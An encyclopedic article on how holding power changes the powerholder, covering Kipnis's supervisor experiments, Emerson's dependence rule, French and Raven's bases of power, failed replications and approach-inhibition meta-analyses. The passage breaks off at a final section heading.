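# The metamorphic effects of power: what controlling others does to the powerholder

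## What psychologists mean by power and how they study it

The metamorphic effects of power are the changes that holding and using power produces in the powerholder. The American social psychologist David Kipnis gave them that name in the 1970s, but the suspicion that power changes people is much older. Plato wanted to keep out of office anyone whom power would tempt to serve himself, and Lord Acton wrote in the nineteenth century that "power tends to corrupt". Most research on the question now comes from social psychology and management studies. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of that research by Sturm and Antonakis, lists findings that powerholders stereotype more, take more risks, feel less compassion for people who suffer, and judge others more strictly than they judge themselves. It also lists findings that power made people more generous.

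A manager may be selfish because the job changed him, or because selfish people seek such jobs more often than others do. Only the first would be a metamorphic effect, and researchers in this field devote much of their ingenuity to telling the two apart.

### Control over what another person wants

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of power, but many experimenters use some version of the one in *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), which is asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. The powerholder controls outcomes that another person, the target, cares about, and the target has less control in return. The outcomes may be good, such as a promotion, or bad, such as a dirty task. Because power depends on what the target cares about, a manager who picks the staff for a high-profile project gets power from that role only over employees who want to be on it.

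This definition leaves out influence, since a powerholder may never give an order and a target may refuse one. Magee and Galinsky separate power from influence because a researcher who defines power as the capacity to influence people can no longer ask when power fails to influence them. Sturm and Antonakis think the definition is too narrow. A charismatic leader can move followers without controlling anything they need, and someone who takes her promises seriously is to some degree in the power of a friend she has promised to help. They instead define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. Their objection is fair for politics and religion, but it matters little here because the experiments that give participants real power mostly give them control over someone's pay, tasks or evaluation.

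Social power in this sense often comes with personal control (many papers call it personal power), which is control over one's own life and choices but not over other people's. A novelist with a private income has plenty of personal control but perhaps no social power, while a junior prison officer may have the reverse. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009) argued in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* that the difference matters for behaviour, and that the two kinds of power have opposite effects on stereotyping.

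Status, which also differs from power, is the respect that other people have for someone. It depends on their opinion, whereas a person can control a budget without being admired. Power and status can each lead to the other, as when colleagues entrust money to someone they respect. But a retired surgeon may keep the respect and lose the control, and Magee and Galinsky expect observers to judge harshly those who have control without respect.

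Feeling powerful is a state of mind, and it can be mistaken. People can hold power without noticing it, and they can feel powerful for a while after just remembering a time when they had power.

### Emerson's dependence rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson disliked talk of "powerful people", as though power were a trait like height. One person may dominate a second and take orders from a third. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, therefore located power in the relation between two parties and derived it from need. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

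*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

Power here means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. It equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls with how easily B could get them elsewhere, taking into account what B would give up by doing so. Likewise, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A's power advantage is the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A.

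Emerson did not specify how wanting something and having alternatives to it combine to determine dependence. In a simple example, dependence can be measured as the dollars a week a party would lose if the relation ended. Suppose a supervisor has four workers who each earn $800 a week, and the best other job in town is worth $500 a week after paying for the longer commute. Each worker's dependence on the supervisor is then $300 a week. The supervisor can replace any one worker from a waiting list but loses about $50 a week in output while the newcomer learns, so the supervisor's dependence on any one worker is about $50 a week. The supervisor's power advantage over each worker is the difference, about $250 a week.

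If a new factory opens and offers the equivalent of $780, each worker's dependence falls to 20, and the supervisor's advantage of 250 becomes a disadvantage of 30, although the supervisor has the same title and the same right to dismiss people. Even without a new factory, the four workers could gain the advantage by agreeing to leave together if the supervisor dismisses any one of them. The waiting list cannot supply a whole crew at once, so losing them would cost the supervisor, say, $2,000 a week. The group's dependence on the supervisor is four times 300, or 1,200, and the supervisor's dependence on the group is 2,000, so the workers now have the advantage. Emerson saw the collective organisation of labour as a historical example of this.

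Workers can also shift the balance by wanting the job less or by offering something the supervisor comes to want. Emerson gave prestige as an example of the second method, because it is easy to give and the receiver often values it highly. Powerful people get a good deal of admiration from people who have something to gain by giving it.

Under this rule, people can have social power only over someone or something that wants things and so can depend on them. Nobody has social power over a hammer, however completely they control it, because a hammer can't depend on anyone. People can also have power without being aware of it. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with, until one of them makes a second friend and so needs the first playmate less. He expected the child with two friends to slowly come to dominate the games, without either child necessarily understanding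 why, and to become more aware of the power as the first playmate agreed more often.

### French and Raven's bases of power

Dependence has more than one source. The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven named five bases of power in a chapter of *Studies in Social Power* (Cartwright, 1959), and their list became the classic one. They defined each base by what the target believes or feels about the powerholder.

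| Base | What the target believes or feels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | This person can give me something I want | A factory adds a piece rate, so that higher output earns more |
| Coercion | This person can punish me | A boss can fire a worker whose output falls below a given level |
| Legitimacy | This person has a right to direct me, and I ought to comply | A foreman assigns work; a judge levies a fine |
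| Expertise | This person knows more than I do and is telling the truth | A client takes a lawyer's advice |
| Reference | I am like this person or group, or want to be | A newcomer takes over the opinions of an admired group |

French and Raven expected the effects of some bases of power to last longer than those of others. They imagined workers who each make 100 pieces a day until a supervisor orders more, and all of them reach 115. When the supervisor goes away for a week, one worker drops back to 100 and two others to 110. When the supervisor leaves again a month later, one of those two drops to 110 again, but the other stays at 115 because he has come to feel that he owes the effort to a legitimate boss. Compliance based on reward or punishment depends on whether anyone is watching, so a supervisor who relies on pay and dismissal has to keep watching. French and Raven also predicted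 that coercion would make the target like the powerholder less and resist more, but that both effects would be weaker if the target thought the coercion legitimate.

French and Raven distinguished the question of what makes a person give in from the question of what determines the behaviour of the person exerting power, and they took up only the first. The metamorphic effects belong to the second. French and Raven's list of the bases of power still helps to sort the experiments, which rely heavily on reward and coercion. Magee and Galinsky define power as control over resources, and they count reward, coercion and expertise as forms of it. They class reference as closer to status and treat legitimacy as separate, since people can hold power that nobody thinks they have a right to.

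### How power enters a study

The most direct method is to give power to some people at random and compare them with people who got none, so that a desire for power cannot explain the result. *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) reports an experiment of this kind with 32 students and university staff. Everyone filled in a leadership questionnaire, and the experimenter pretended to use the answers to choose a manager. The managers learned that they would direct subordinates in building a Lego model, evaluate them in private and divide a $15 bonus.

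Before any building began, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack, supposedly as a pretest for another study. They held 16 against a dealer's ten. A player in that position usually loses, and most professionals refuse another card even though taking one improves the odds. Twelve of the 13 managers took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates and 10 of 17 other people who had no role. This suggests that having power made the managers more likely to take a card, and that being a subordinate did not make the others less likely to.

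The experiment was small, and if one more manager had declined the card, the gap between managers and subordinates would have failed the usual test of statistical significance, which requires that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. The managers also never supervised anyone, because the session ended before the building started. Dividing the bonus gave them a say over their own pay as well as their subordinates', so the experiment mixed personal control with social power, as Galinsky and colleagues acknowledge. Sturm and Antonakis prefer variants of the dictator game, in which one player divides real money with a passive partner and the experimenter can vary how many partners the decision affects.

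The recall manipulation asks people to remember having or lacking power instead of assigning them a role. In a second experiment, Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to write about a time they had power over someone, and others to write about a time someone had power over them. Each student then went alone into a room where a desk fan blew at the chair. To reinforce the memory, those who had written about having power divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the rest guessed how such a person would divide them. Nobody had told the students whether they could touch the fan. Eighteen of the 26 who had recalled having power moved it or turned it off, compared with 14 of the 33 who had recalled someone having power over them. The method is cheap and very common, but it gives nobody any new power, and critics suspect that it changes more than the sense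 of power.

Word priming is a subtler method, in which participants again hold no power. They unscramble sentences or complete word fragments, some related to power, without learning what the words are for. Galinsky and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which John Bargh and his co-workers found that power-related fragments led men with a predisposition toward sexual harassment to view women in sexual terms. Sturm and Antonakis think priming may be better than recall because participants are less likely to guess the purpose, but they note that psychologists have argued over priming too.

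Researchers also measure the power that people already have outside the laboratory. Some use rank, as in a study of a college fraternity that counted active members as powerful and new recruits as powerless. Others use questionnaires such as the Sense of Power Scale, on which people rate their own power in their relationships. Field studies can capture chronic power, which people hold for months or years, whereas laboratory studies mostly produce momentary power, which people feel for minutes. But people in field studies are not randomly assigned to their ranks. If bullies seek promotion, researchers will find bullies in high positions even if promotion changes no one.

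### Reading the results

Many of these studies report an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. In the fan experiment, a rater scored the essays for how much action they contained. Essays about having power averaged 4.27 on a seven-point scale and the others averaged 3.45, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so *d* is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The correlation *r* measures how closely two quantities, such as rank and rudeness, rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and by itself it cannot show which quantity affects the other.

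Publication bias arises because journals accept studies that found an effect more readily than studies that found none, so the average published effect tends to be too large. Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what the experimenter expects. For example, a student who has just written a page about being in charge may guess what the next task is meant to test and act as expected.

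A replication repeats an earlier study, often with more participants, to see whether it gets the same result. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel's experiment on social and personal power had 113 participants, and *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) reports a repeat with 295. In the original, both kinds of power increased approach, the readiness to go after rewards, but the replication did not find this effect. As in the original, people with social power stereotyped less than people with personal power. However, neither group differed significantly from a control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in the original. *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions* (2023), with 377 participants, also found that the two kinds had different effects, this time on how warm and how competent people judged the rich or the poor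 to be. These results give reason to treat social and personal power separately, but there is little reason yet to trust any one estimate of how far their effects differ.

### What counts as corruption

Corruption in this literature covers five changes in how powerholders regard or treat other people, and seldom means bribery. Devaluation is rating a target's work, ability or worth lower than the same performance would otherwise earn. Social distance is feeling separate from the target. Indifference to distress is a weakened emotional response to the target's suffering. Objectification is valuing a person for their usefulness to one's goals and not for other human qualities. Self-serving conduct, the most familiar of the five, is taking more than a fair share or breaking a rule that one enforces on others.

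These five can occur separately. A head chef may think a young cook brilliant but take no interest in him beyond the plates he turns out, which is objectification without devaluation. A manager may rate every subordinate accurately and still keep most of the bonus. A judge may keep her distance from everyone in the courtroom in order to be fair to them. So a study that finds one of the five has not shown that the others are present.

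Acting more freely is not bad in itself, since a student who switches off an unpleasant fan harms nobody. In their third experiment, Galinsky and colleagues tested this point with shared resources, where participants could act by taking from a common fund or by giving to one. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to act in both cases.

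## Kipnis's experiments on supervisors who devalue their workers

The framers of the American constitution divided power among three branches of government because they feared what too much of it would do. Kipnis cited this to show how old the worry is, and he noticed that psychologists had done very little to test it. They had mostly studied people subject to power, and few had asked how giving orders changes a person's view of himself and of those who carry out the orders.

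Kipnis (1972) ran an experiment on 28 students, published as *Does Power Corrupt?*. He predicted that supervisors with formal powers would use them, take credit for their workers' efforts, think less of the workers and keep away from them, and the results matched these predictions. Later researchers have had mixed success replicating these effects, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts of Kipnis's explanation than for others.

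### Supervising people who did not exist

Kipnis told the students that they would supervise a group of employees in another building. He had invented the employees and decided in advance how much they would produce, so encouraging or threatening them did not change the output. Differences in how supervisors rated the workers therefore could not be due to differences in output.

Half of the students could raise or cut a worker's pay, transfer the worker or dismiss him, as a real manager might. The other half had the title of supervisor but could only try to persuade their workers.

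Accounts of the experiment differ on who the students were. Kipnis's abstract calls them undergraduates, and Festa (1991), in *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes*, describes them as university juniors and seniors. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, calls them MBA students in one place and business students in another. They were probably undergraduates studying business.

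Whether Kipnis's supervisors were undergraduates matters because MacLellan suspected that business students might be unusually ready to use power. He cites a 1973 study in which MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate other people. He also cites a game in which players could pool their tokens for a shared bonus, and business and economics students contributed much less readily than nurses. The evidence on MBA students is much less relevant if Kipnis's supervisors were undergraduates. In any case, a sample of ruthless students could explain why the supervisors with powers used them so freely, but it could not easily explain why they rated the workers lower than supervisors without those powers did, since both groups came from the same pool.

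The supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion alone in only 32 of them (16%). The supervisors without powers relied on persuasion every time, but Kipnis's design gave them no other means. The 16% is more informative, because the supervisors with powers could have used persuasion alone every time. However, the 198 attempts came from only 14 people, so a few students who were quick to offer raises or threaten dismissal could have changed the total considerably.

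When the work was over, the supervisors rated each worker's ability and value to the company, and said whether they would rehire the worker or recommend a promotion. Supervisors with powers gave significantly lower ratings. Within that group, the more often a supervisor had tried to influence the workers, the less he thought they were worth.

Kipnis also asked the supervisors why the workers had made an effort. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to say that the workers were self-motivated, while supervisors with powers more often pointed to something external, such as pay. He then asked whether the supervisors would like to meet a worker over a coffee or a Coke. Of those without powers, 79% said yes, compared with 35% of those with powers.

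In groups of 14, those percentages correspond to 11 and 5 students, a difference of six. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance on Fisher's exact test, a cautious method for small samples. The result is consistent with the others but is weak evidence by itself.

Kipnis had also expected power to raise the supervisors' self-esteem, but he found no difference between those with powers and those without. This makes it harder to explain the powerful supervisors' low ratings of their workers as the conceit of people who feel superior to everyone. MacLellan notes that a 2007 study did find that power goes with higher self-esteem, so the question remained open.

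### Why control might lead to contempt

Kipnis explained these results with a theory about how people explain behaviour. Suppose two managers each have a clerk who finishes the month's invoices on time. One manager asked for them by Friday and left the rest to her clerk, while the other threatened to cut his clerk's pay if they were late. The manager who asked has more reason to think her clerk is conscientious, because even a lazy clerk might have finished the invoices to avoid a pay cut.

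The managers are reasoning well up to this point, since a threat does make good work weaker evidence of good character. But a manager who threatened his clerk should conclude only that he cannot tell whether the clerk is conscientious. Kipnis thought that such managers go further and decide that their own orders caused the work. In his 1976 book *The Powerholders*, he proposed that the more directive the means of influence, and the more reliably people comply, the more the powerholder will believe that he, rather than the target, controls the target's behaviour.

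The theory also has to explain why a manager would look down on someone whose behaviour he believes he controls, since a rider does not despise a horse for turning when he pulls the reins. Kipnis borrowed an idea from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who thought that people in the West dislike being reminded of the limits of their free will. Kipnis conjectured, but did not test, that they may therefore avoid people who seem not to control their own behaviour, and "at some level feel contemptuous of them".

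If the theory is right, the process can reinforce itself. A manager who believes that his staff work only because he makes them will see good reason to keep controlling them. Kipnis later wrote that people in this position may refuse to share power because they sincerely believe that the others are incapable of taking part in decisions, rather than out of greed for power. Festa points out that when workers do well, the manager credits his supervision, and when they do badly, he blames their laziness or lack of ability.

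The table sets out the steps of the theory and what Kipnis did about each of them in 1972.

| Step | What Kipnis did in the 1972 experiment |
|---|---|
| Powers are available | Gave them to half of the supervisors |
| The supervisor uses them | Counted the attempts at influence and the means used in each |
| The worker complies | Fixed the output in advance, so no real worker complied with anything |
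| The supervisor credits the powers | Asked the supervisors what explained the workers' effort |
| The worker looks unmotivated | Read this from the same answers |
| The supervisor thinks less of the worker | Collected ratings of ability, value, rehiring and promotion |
| The supervisor keeps a distance | Asked whether the supervisor would like to meet a worker |

Kipnis varied only whether the supervisors had powers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that having powers led to harsher ratings, different explanations of effort and less desire to meet the workers. It does not show that the explanations caused the ratings, or that the ratings reduced the desire to meet. The supervisors gave all of these answers after the work was over, and one who had come to dislike the workers might then have decided that they worked only for the money.

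Having power may also have lowered the ratings before anyone used it. A student given a list of pay cuts, transfers and dismissals may infer that the workers need them. Supervisors who made more influence attempts gave lower ratings, which is some evidence against this explanation, since every supervisor with powers had the same list. But supervisors who started out with a low opinion of the workers might also have tried to influence them more often. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to set how much each supervisor tries to influence the workers.

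Some of the low ratings may also have been justified. A supervisor who gives a worker two raises to get the standard output is paying more for the same work, and he could reasonably conclude that the worker is less valuable to the company. The raises would not make the worker any less able, so the ratings of ability are better evidence of devaluation than the ratings of value. Likewise, a supervisor may turn down coffee with someone he might have to dismiss because he would find it awkward or wants to stay fair.

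### Telling leaders how to lead

Kipnis got closer to the middle of the causal chain by assigning leadership styles instead of powers. In *Why Do I Like Thee*, Kipnis, Schmidt and colleagues (1981) randomly assigned undergraduates to lead groups that made paper aeroplanes, this time with real people as subordinates. They gave each leader written instructions to behave either autocratically or democratically.

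The experiment compared two explanations of why democratic leaders might think better of their groups. People may work better under democratic leaders, who then rate them higher for it. Or democratic leaders may use gentler influence, conclude that the group is motivated, and therefore rate its members higher. Kipnis's theory gives the second explanation, and it predicts higher ratings even if both kinds of group make equally good aeroplanes.

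Kipnis and his colleagues compared the explanations with path analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two quantities runs through a third. Suppose that leaders with a democratic style rate their group's motivation half a standard deviation higher than autocratic leaders do. Suppose also that, among leaders with the same style, each extra standard deviation of rated motivation goes with an evaluation 0.6 standard deviations higher. The path from style through motivation to evaluation then accounts for 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 standard deviations. If democratic leaders' evaluations are 0.3 higher overall, this path accounts for the whole difference. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

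The actual data fitted Kipnis's explanation better. The leaders' methods of influence and, most of all, their beliefs about the group's motivation linked leadership style to evaluation. This is better evidence for the intermediate steps in his explanation than the 1972 experiment provided.

But in path analysis, the researcher assumes the order of the steps. The belief about motivation and the evaluation were both the leader's opinions, and people tend to credit someone they like with several virtues at once. A leader may have warmed to a friendly group and then rated its members as both motivated and good at the task. Random assignment establishes what came first in the path, but not the order of the two opinions at the end. Festa adds that nearly all the groups did well, so the experiment could not show what leaders conclude when people fail.

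Festa therefore varied reported performance as well as leadership style. He had 131 leaders each direct two subordinates in a problem-solving task that used baseball statistics, and told each leader which style to adopt. Afterwards he gave each group a made-up score that was low, average or high. If controlling people leads to devaluing them, the autocratic leaders should have thought less of their subordinates.

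Autocratic and democratic leaders did not differ significantly in how they evaluated their subordinates or themselves, or in how much social distance they wanted. The invented scores had a large effect on the evaluations. Leaders who believed their group had scored well thought that their subordinates had behaved better and been more effective, and they thought the same of themselves. Festa explains this by implicit theories, the beliefs people already hold about how successful groups behave. Leaders who hear that their group succeeded assume that it behaved in those ways.

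It is hard to say why Festa's result differs from the one in 1981. Festa's autocratic leaders gave orders without controlling anyone's pay or job, and perhaps leaders discount other people's effort only when they can credit it to a reward or a threat. Festa's leaders may also have credited their script with whatever they achieved, but the leaders in 1981 had a script as well. Festa's experiment had many more leaders than the 1972 study, and its null result deserves at least as much weight as the early positive result.

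The effect of the scores also matters for how far the 1972 findings apply to real jobs. Kipnis kept output constant, which is the right way to isolate the effect of power. In most workplaces, however, some people visibly do better than others, and a manager's view of his staff may depend far more on their performance than on how he gives orders.

### Couples, housewives and managers

Kipnis also looked for the same changes outside the laboratory. In *Metamorphic Effects of Power* (1976), Kipnis, Castell and colleagues studied dating and married couples, and housewives who employed maids. In the couples, people who used strong means of influence, which leave the target little choice, had more control over joint decisions, expressed less affection for their partners and evaluated them less favourably. Festa also counts the study of housewives and maids as support for the theory.

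These samples extend the theory beyond students giving orders to strangers. Spouses know each other far better than a supervisor knows workers who are only names on a production report, so it would be surprising if controlling a partner still made someone think less of them. The employers of maids are more like Kipnis's supervisors, since they could dismiss the person they were judging.

The field studies did not assign anyone to be domineering. A husband may make demands because he already has a low opinion of his wife, or a couple who are unhappy for other reasons may become both colder and more demanding. Festa raises this objection and concludes that only experiments can settle the direction of cause.

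There is good evidence for the reverse effect, in which poor work makes managers harsher. Festa cites a 1981 review of leadership research in which Gary Yukl reported that leaders usually respond to subordinates' poor performance by supervising more closely, giving more directions, criticising and punishing more, praising less and becoming less considerate. A survey that finds that harsh managers have low opinions of their staff could therefore be measuring only this effect.

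The two effects could also work together. A manager who tightens control because a worker has done badly may then credit any improvement to that control, and so never regain his good opinion of the worker. If so, a single bad month might hurt the worker's reputation long after his output had recovered. Neither the field studies nor the short experiments followed anyone long enough to test this.

Kipnis, Schmidt and Wilkinson (1980) found in *Intraorganizational Influence Tactics* that people relied on reasoning most often with their bosses, less often with their co-workers, and least often with their subordinates. This supports the early part of the chain in ordinary jobs. A person who has to explain himself to his boss can skip the explanation with his assistant, and he may skip it just when the chain would begin to change his view of her.

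*An Analysis of Power in a Work Setting* (Brief, Aldag and Russell, 1979) is relevant to a later step in the chain. MacLellan cites it for cases in which people attribute subordinates' effort to the powerholder's authoritarian supervision, which is close to what the chain predicts.

Many supervisors in ordinary jobs know much more about their workers than Kipnis's students did. A head nurse, for example, sees how a junior nurse treats patients, handles an emergency and behaves at the end of a long shift, and this might easily outweigh the inference that the junior works only because someone tells her to. Even without a low opinion of the people she supervises, the head nurse might keep a social distance from them because it is the custom, or because she will have to evaluate them.

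### Attempts to repeat the 1972 experiment

More than forty years after the experiment, MacLellan looked for a replication and found none. He searched databases, went through the articles that cite Kipnis, and wrote to specialists including Deborah Gruenfeld and Jeffrey Pfeffer, none of whom knew of a published one.

Imai repeated Kipnis's experiments with Japanese undergraduates in 1994 and did not find the metamorphic effects. The difference may be cultural. Japan ranked 59th for assertiveness in a survey of 62 societies, and some researchers argue that people there are less inclined to see their relationships in terms of who influences whom. Kipnis's theory may even allow for this result, since he explicitly tied his conjecture about contempt to Western ideas of free will. But a simpler explanation is that the original effect was weaker than it looked, or was due to chance in a sample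 of 28. One failed replication in another country is not enough to decide between these explanations.

MacLellan then ran his own pilot as an undergraduate thesis. He recruited by writing to entire MBA and international development programmes at two universities, offering a $10 gift card for an hour's work. Seven people took part, four MBA students and three international development students. Each supervised two invented workers by email while the workers supposedly filled in Sudoku puzzles for three rounds of three minutes. The standard output was 10 numbers a round. One worker's output was given as 11, 10 and 13, and the other's as 7, 7 and 12.

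Four of the participants could offer a raise of two dollars a round, threaten to deduct two dollars, or fire a worker. The other three had no such powers. MacLellan reports that supervisors in both groups almost never used power, whereas Kipnis's supervisors used it in 84% of their attempts. He thinks the most likely reason is that management norms have changed and people now find open use of power less acceptable.

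This comparison is unreliable because MacLellan counted only threats of punishment. He left out offers of a raise for better performance, which all four supervisors with powers made. Kipnis treated control over raises as one of the institutional powers, so by his standard all four used power at least once. Their preference for raises over threats does not show that they were reluctant to use their powers.

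MacLellan also reports the figures inconsistently. In his abstract, supervisors with powers made a threat in one of 16 attempts and those without powers in one of 12, but in his results section the two figures are reversed. The abstract is right, because each participant wrote to two workers after each of the first two rounds, so the four supervisors with powers sent 16 messages and the three without powers sent 12. The threat from the group without powers is odd, because the person who made it had no authority to carry it out.

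Seven people are too few to show much, even with a perfect count. MacLellan found no apparent difference in how the two groups rated the workers, but a moderate difference would be nearly impossible to see with groups of four and three. All four MBA students, including the two who had powers, were willing to meet their workers for a beer or coffee, but two people are too few to overturn Kipnis's finding on social distance.

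The pilot had other weaknesses that a larger version would need to fix. Three of the seven participants questioned whether the workers existed, and a supervisor who suspects that he is writing to nobody has little reason to resent the workers or feel proud of controlling them. Nothing depended on the workers' output either, and MacLellan recommends paying supervisors more when their workers do better.

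Another problem is that all participants first described a hierarchical relationship from their past, as part of a questionnaire on objectification. This task closely resembles the recall manipulation and may have changed how participants felt before MacLellan gave any of them powers, blurring the contrast he wanted to test.

### Power and performance ratings in general

More research exists on the simpler claim that power lowers a person's ratings of others. Georgesen and Harris (1998), in *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?*, did a meta-analysis of studies of power and performance evaluation, averaging their effect sizes and giving more weight to the more precise studies. They found that as evaluators' power rose, their ratings of others fell and their ratings of themselves rose, though both effects were modest.

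The finding on self-ratings is consistent with Kipnis's failure to find a change in self-esteem, because a manager can think he did an excellent job this quarter without thinking better of himself as a person. Kipnis's theory treated the two separately, and predicted that powerholders would both feel better about themselves and judge themselves more effective than the people they controlled.

The meta-analysis gives the devaluation effect much broader support than Kipnis's 28 students could, though publication bias may have made the average too large. The average can't be used to determine why bosses rate their staff low, because each of the possible causes would lower the ratings. A boss may credit himself with his staff's work, as Kipnis thought, give them too little attention to notice what they do well, or want to protect his position from a talented deputy.

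## Keltner's approach-inhibition theory and the power paradox

Kipnis thought that powerholders feel contempt for subordinates because they take credit for the subordinates' work. That cannot explain why the blackjack players and the students with the fan acted more freely when they felt powerful, since they had no subordinate's work to judge. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposed a theory that covers these cases too and soon dominated research on power. The theory starts from the powerholder's circumstances rather than his opinion of others.

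### From resources to action

In this theory, approach means pursuing rewards, and inhibition means watching for danger and holding back. Everyone does both, but Keltner and colleagues argued that power shifts the balance toward approach. Powerful people have more money, help and attention to draw on and face less risk of interference or punishment, so they notice opportunities more than dangers, feel better, think more automatically (by habit and first impression) and act on impulse more readily. People without power depend on others for what they want and may suffer for displeasing them, so they watch for threats and for what other people want, feel worse, think more deliberately and hold back.

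Suppose a director presents a plan to a department head and a temporary worker whose contract ends next month, and both think the plan is bad. The department head sees a chance to promote her own plan, feels confident and interrupts. The temporary worker studies the director's face, worries about his contract, rehearses a polite objection and keeps quiet. His objection may have been better than hers, and she isn't necessarily more selfish than he is.

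Keltner and colleagues drew twelve predictions from this mechanism. They predicted, for example, that powerful people behave more consistently across situations, presumably because they adjust less to whoever is in the room, and that they are more likely to behave in socially inappropriate ways. They also expected the effects to depend on how secure the power is, whether the powerholder has to answer to anyone, and the powerholder's personality and culture.

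Under this theory, resources and freedom from interference may be enough to change a person. A novelist with a private income has plenty of both without controlling anybody, so personal control could produce some of the same changes as social power.

### Tests of the theory across many studies

The largest test of the theory so far is *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025). This meta-analysis combined 1,712 effect sizes from 432 manuscripts, covering 813 samples and 269,534 people.

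Sabey and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking, more positive feeling and less inhibited behaviour. It was also associated with less attention to threats, less deliberate thinking and less negative feeling. The approach effects were larger than the inhibition effects, so power seems to draw people toward opportunities more than it makes them less cautious.

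They also estimated how power affects behaviour, and found that feelings accounted for most of the indirect effect. According to *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's own university, powerful people reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without power reported more fear, nervousness and distress. Psychologists had tended to assume that power works mainly by changing how people think. If feeling matters more, asking an overconfident manager to reason more carefully may miss much of the problem.

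This conclusion about feelings is less secure than the finding that power and behaviour go together. Like Kipnis's path analysis of the aeroplane groups, it rests on an assumed causal order, and people may feel good because they have just spoken up and won an argument.

In a smaller meta-analysis, *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) measured only how strongly power is related to behaviour. They combined 261 effects from 154 papers, 63 of them in Chinese, and split approach and inhibition each into a positive and a negative kind. The correlations in the table are corrected for imprecise measurement, which would otherwise make the relations look weaker than they are.

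| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Effects | Correlation with power (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive approach | Speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 113 | 0.21 (0.16 to 0.26) |
| Negative approach | Aggression, dishonesty, self-serving conduct | 80 | 0.19 (0.13 to 0.25) |
| Positive inhibition | Helping, donating, trusting | 41 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.00) |
| Negative inhibition | Silence, avoidance, compliance | 27 | −0.24 (−0.32 to −0.16) |

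The correlation with power was 0.20 for approach behaviour as a whole and −0.14 for inhibition, so the approach effect was again larger. A correlation of 0.20 is modest. If power and approach behaviour both followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average power would also be above average in approach behaviour, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

The results also varied a great deal between studies. Wei and Jiao estimated that the true correlation between power and approach behaviour falls between −0.14 and 0.51 in 80% of settings. In some settings, then, more powerful people probably show less approach behaviour, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

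Wei and Jiao searched for unpublished dissertations as well as journal articles, which helps protect against publication bias. They also calculated fail-safe numbers, or how many missing studies with no effect would make a result statistically insignificant. A common rule is that this number should be more than five times the number of effects, plus ten. For approach behaviour, with 193 effects, the threshold was 975 and the fail-safe number was 8,620. For positive inhibition, the threshold was 215 and the fail-safe number was only 139, so the weak negative relation between power and helping is the least secure of the four.

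The fail-safe numbers look unreliable. Wei and Jiao give 25,024 for positive approach alone, but 8,620 for positive and negative approach together. Adding 80 effects in the same direction should have raised the number. The method also assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average, but some of them may have found the opposite effect.

### Feeling powerful and holding a high position

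Wei and Jiao separated objective power, such as rank or a chief executive's control of a company, from subjective power, the sense that one can influence others. Subjective power had a correlation of 0.23 with approach behaviour, compared with only 0.09 for objective power. The two kinds of power correlated at 0.42, so many people in high positions do not feel especially powerful, and some people in low positions do.

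Wei and Jiao take this to mean that objective power changes behaviour mostly when people notice it, which fits Emerson's point that people can have power without being aware of it. But at least part of the gap may come from the surveys, in which the same person often rates both his own influence and his own behaviour. Someone who likes to think well of himself may say that he has a lot of influence and that he often speaks up. Such answers would produce a correlation even if power had no effect on behaviour.

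Wei and Jiao's subjective category also includes recall manipulations and role-playing experiments, so a student whom an experimenter appoints as manager counts as having subjective power, even if she really controls a bonus for an hour. The comparison therefore partly contrasts laboratory and questionnaire studies with studies of real positions.

People with more objective power, meaning those in higher positions, showed slightly more inhibition (a correlation of 0.09), although the theory predicts less. Wei and Jiao acknowledge that this figure comes from only five samples. Their category of inhibition also includes helping and self-sacrifice, so a senior manager who looks after her staff would score higher on inhibition without being timid.

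The correlation between subjective power and approach behaviour was also stronger in countries with greater power distance, which is the extent to which people in a society accept that power is unequal. On the index that Wei and Jiao used, China scores 80 and the United States 40, and their estimates imply that the correlation is about 0.16 higher in a country like China than in one like the United States. This may be because people are less willing to challenge a powerful person where power distance is high, so the powerful person has less reason for restraint. But studies from different countries also differ in their participants and methods, so power distance might not be the cause.

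Power can also make people hesitate. In the *Avoidant authority* experiment, members of the United States Armed Forces worked through emergencies in which every option was bad. Those with more power found the decisions harder and were more likely to avoid choosing. The effect was stronger for decisions in fields where they had experience.

This result goes against the idea that power makes people decisive, but it makes sense given what power brings in each case. A student who manages a Lego team can gain a bonus and has little to lose, whereas an officer who chooses between two ways of losing lives gets responsibility for the deaths along with the authority. Keltner and colleagues said that power brings rewards and freedom, and they expected accountability to influence its effects. Their mechanism gives little reason to expect bold action where power mostly brings blame.

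### Why disinhibition is not corruption

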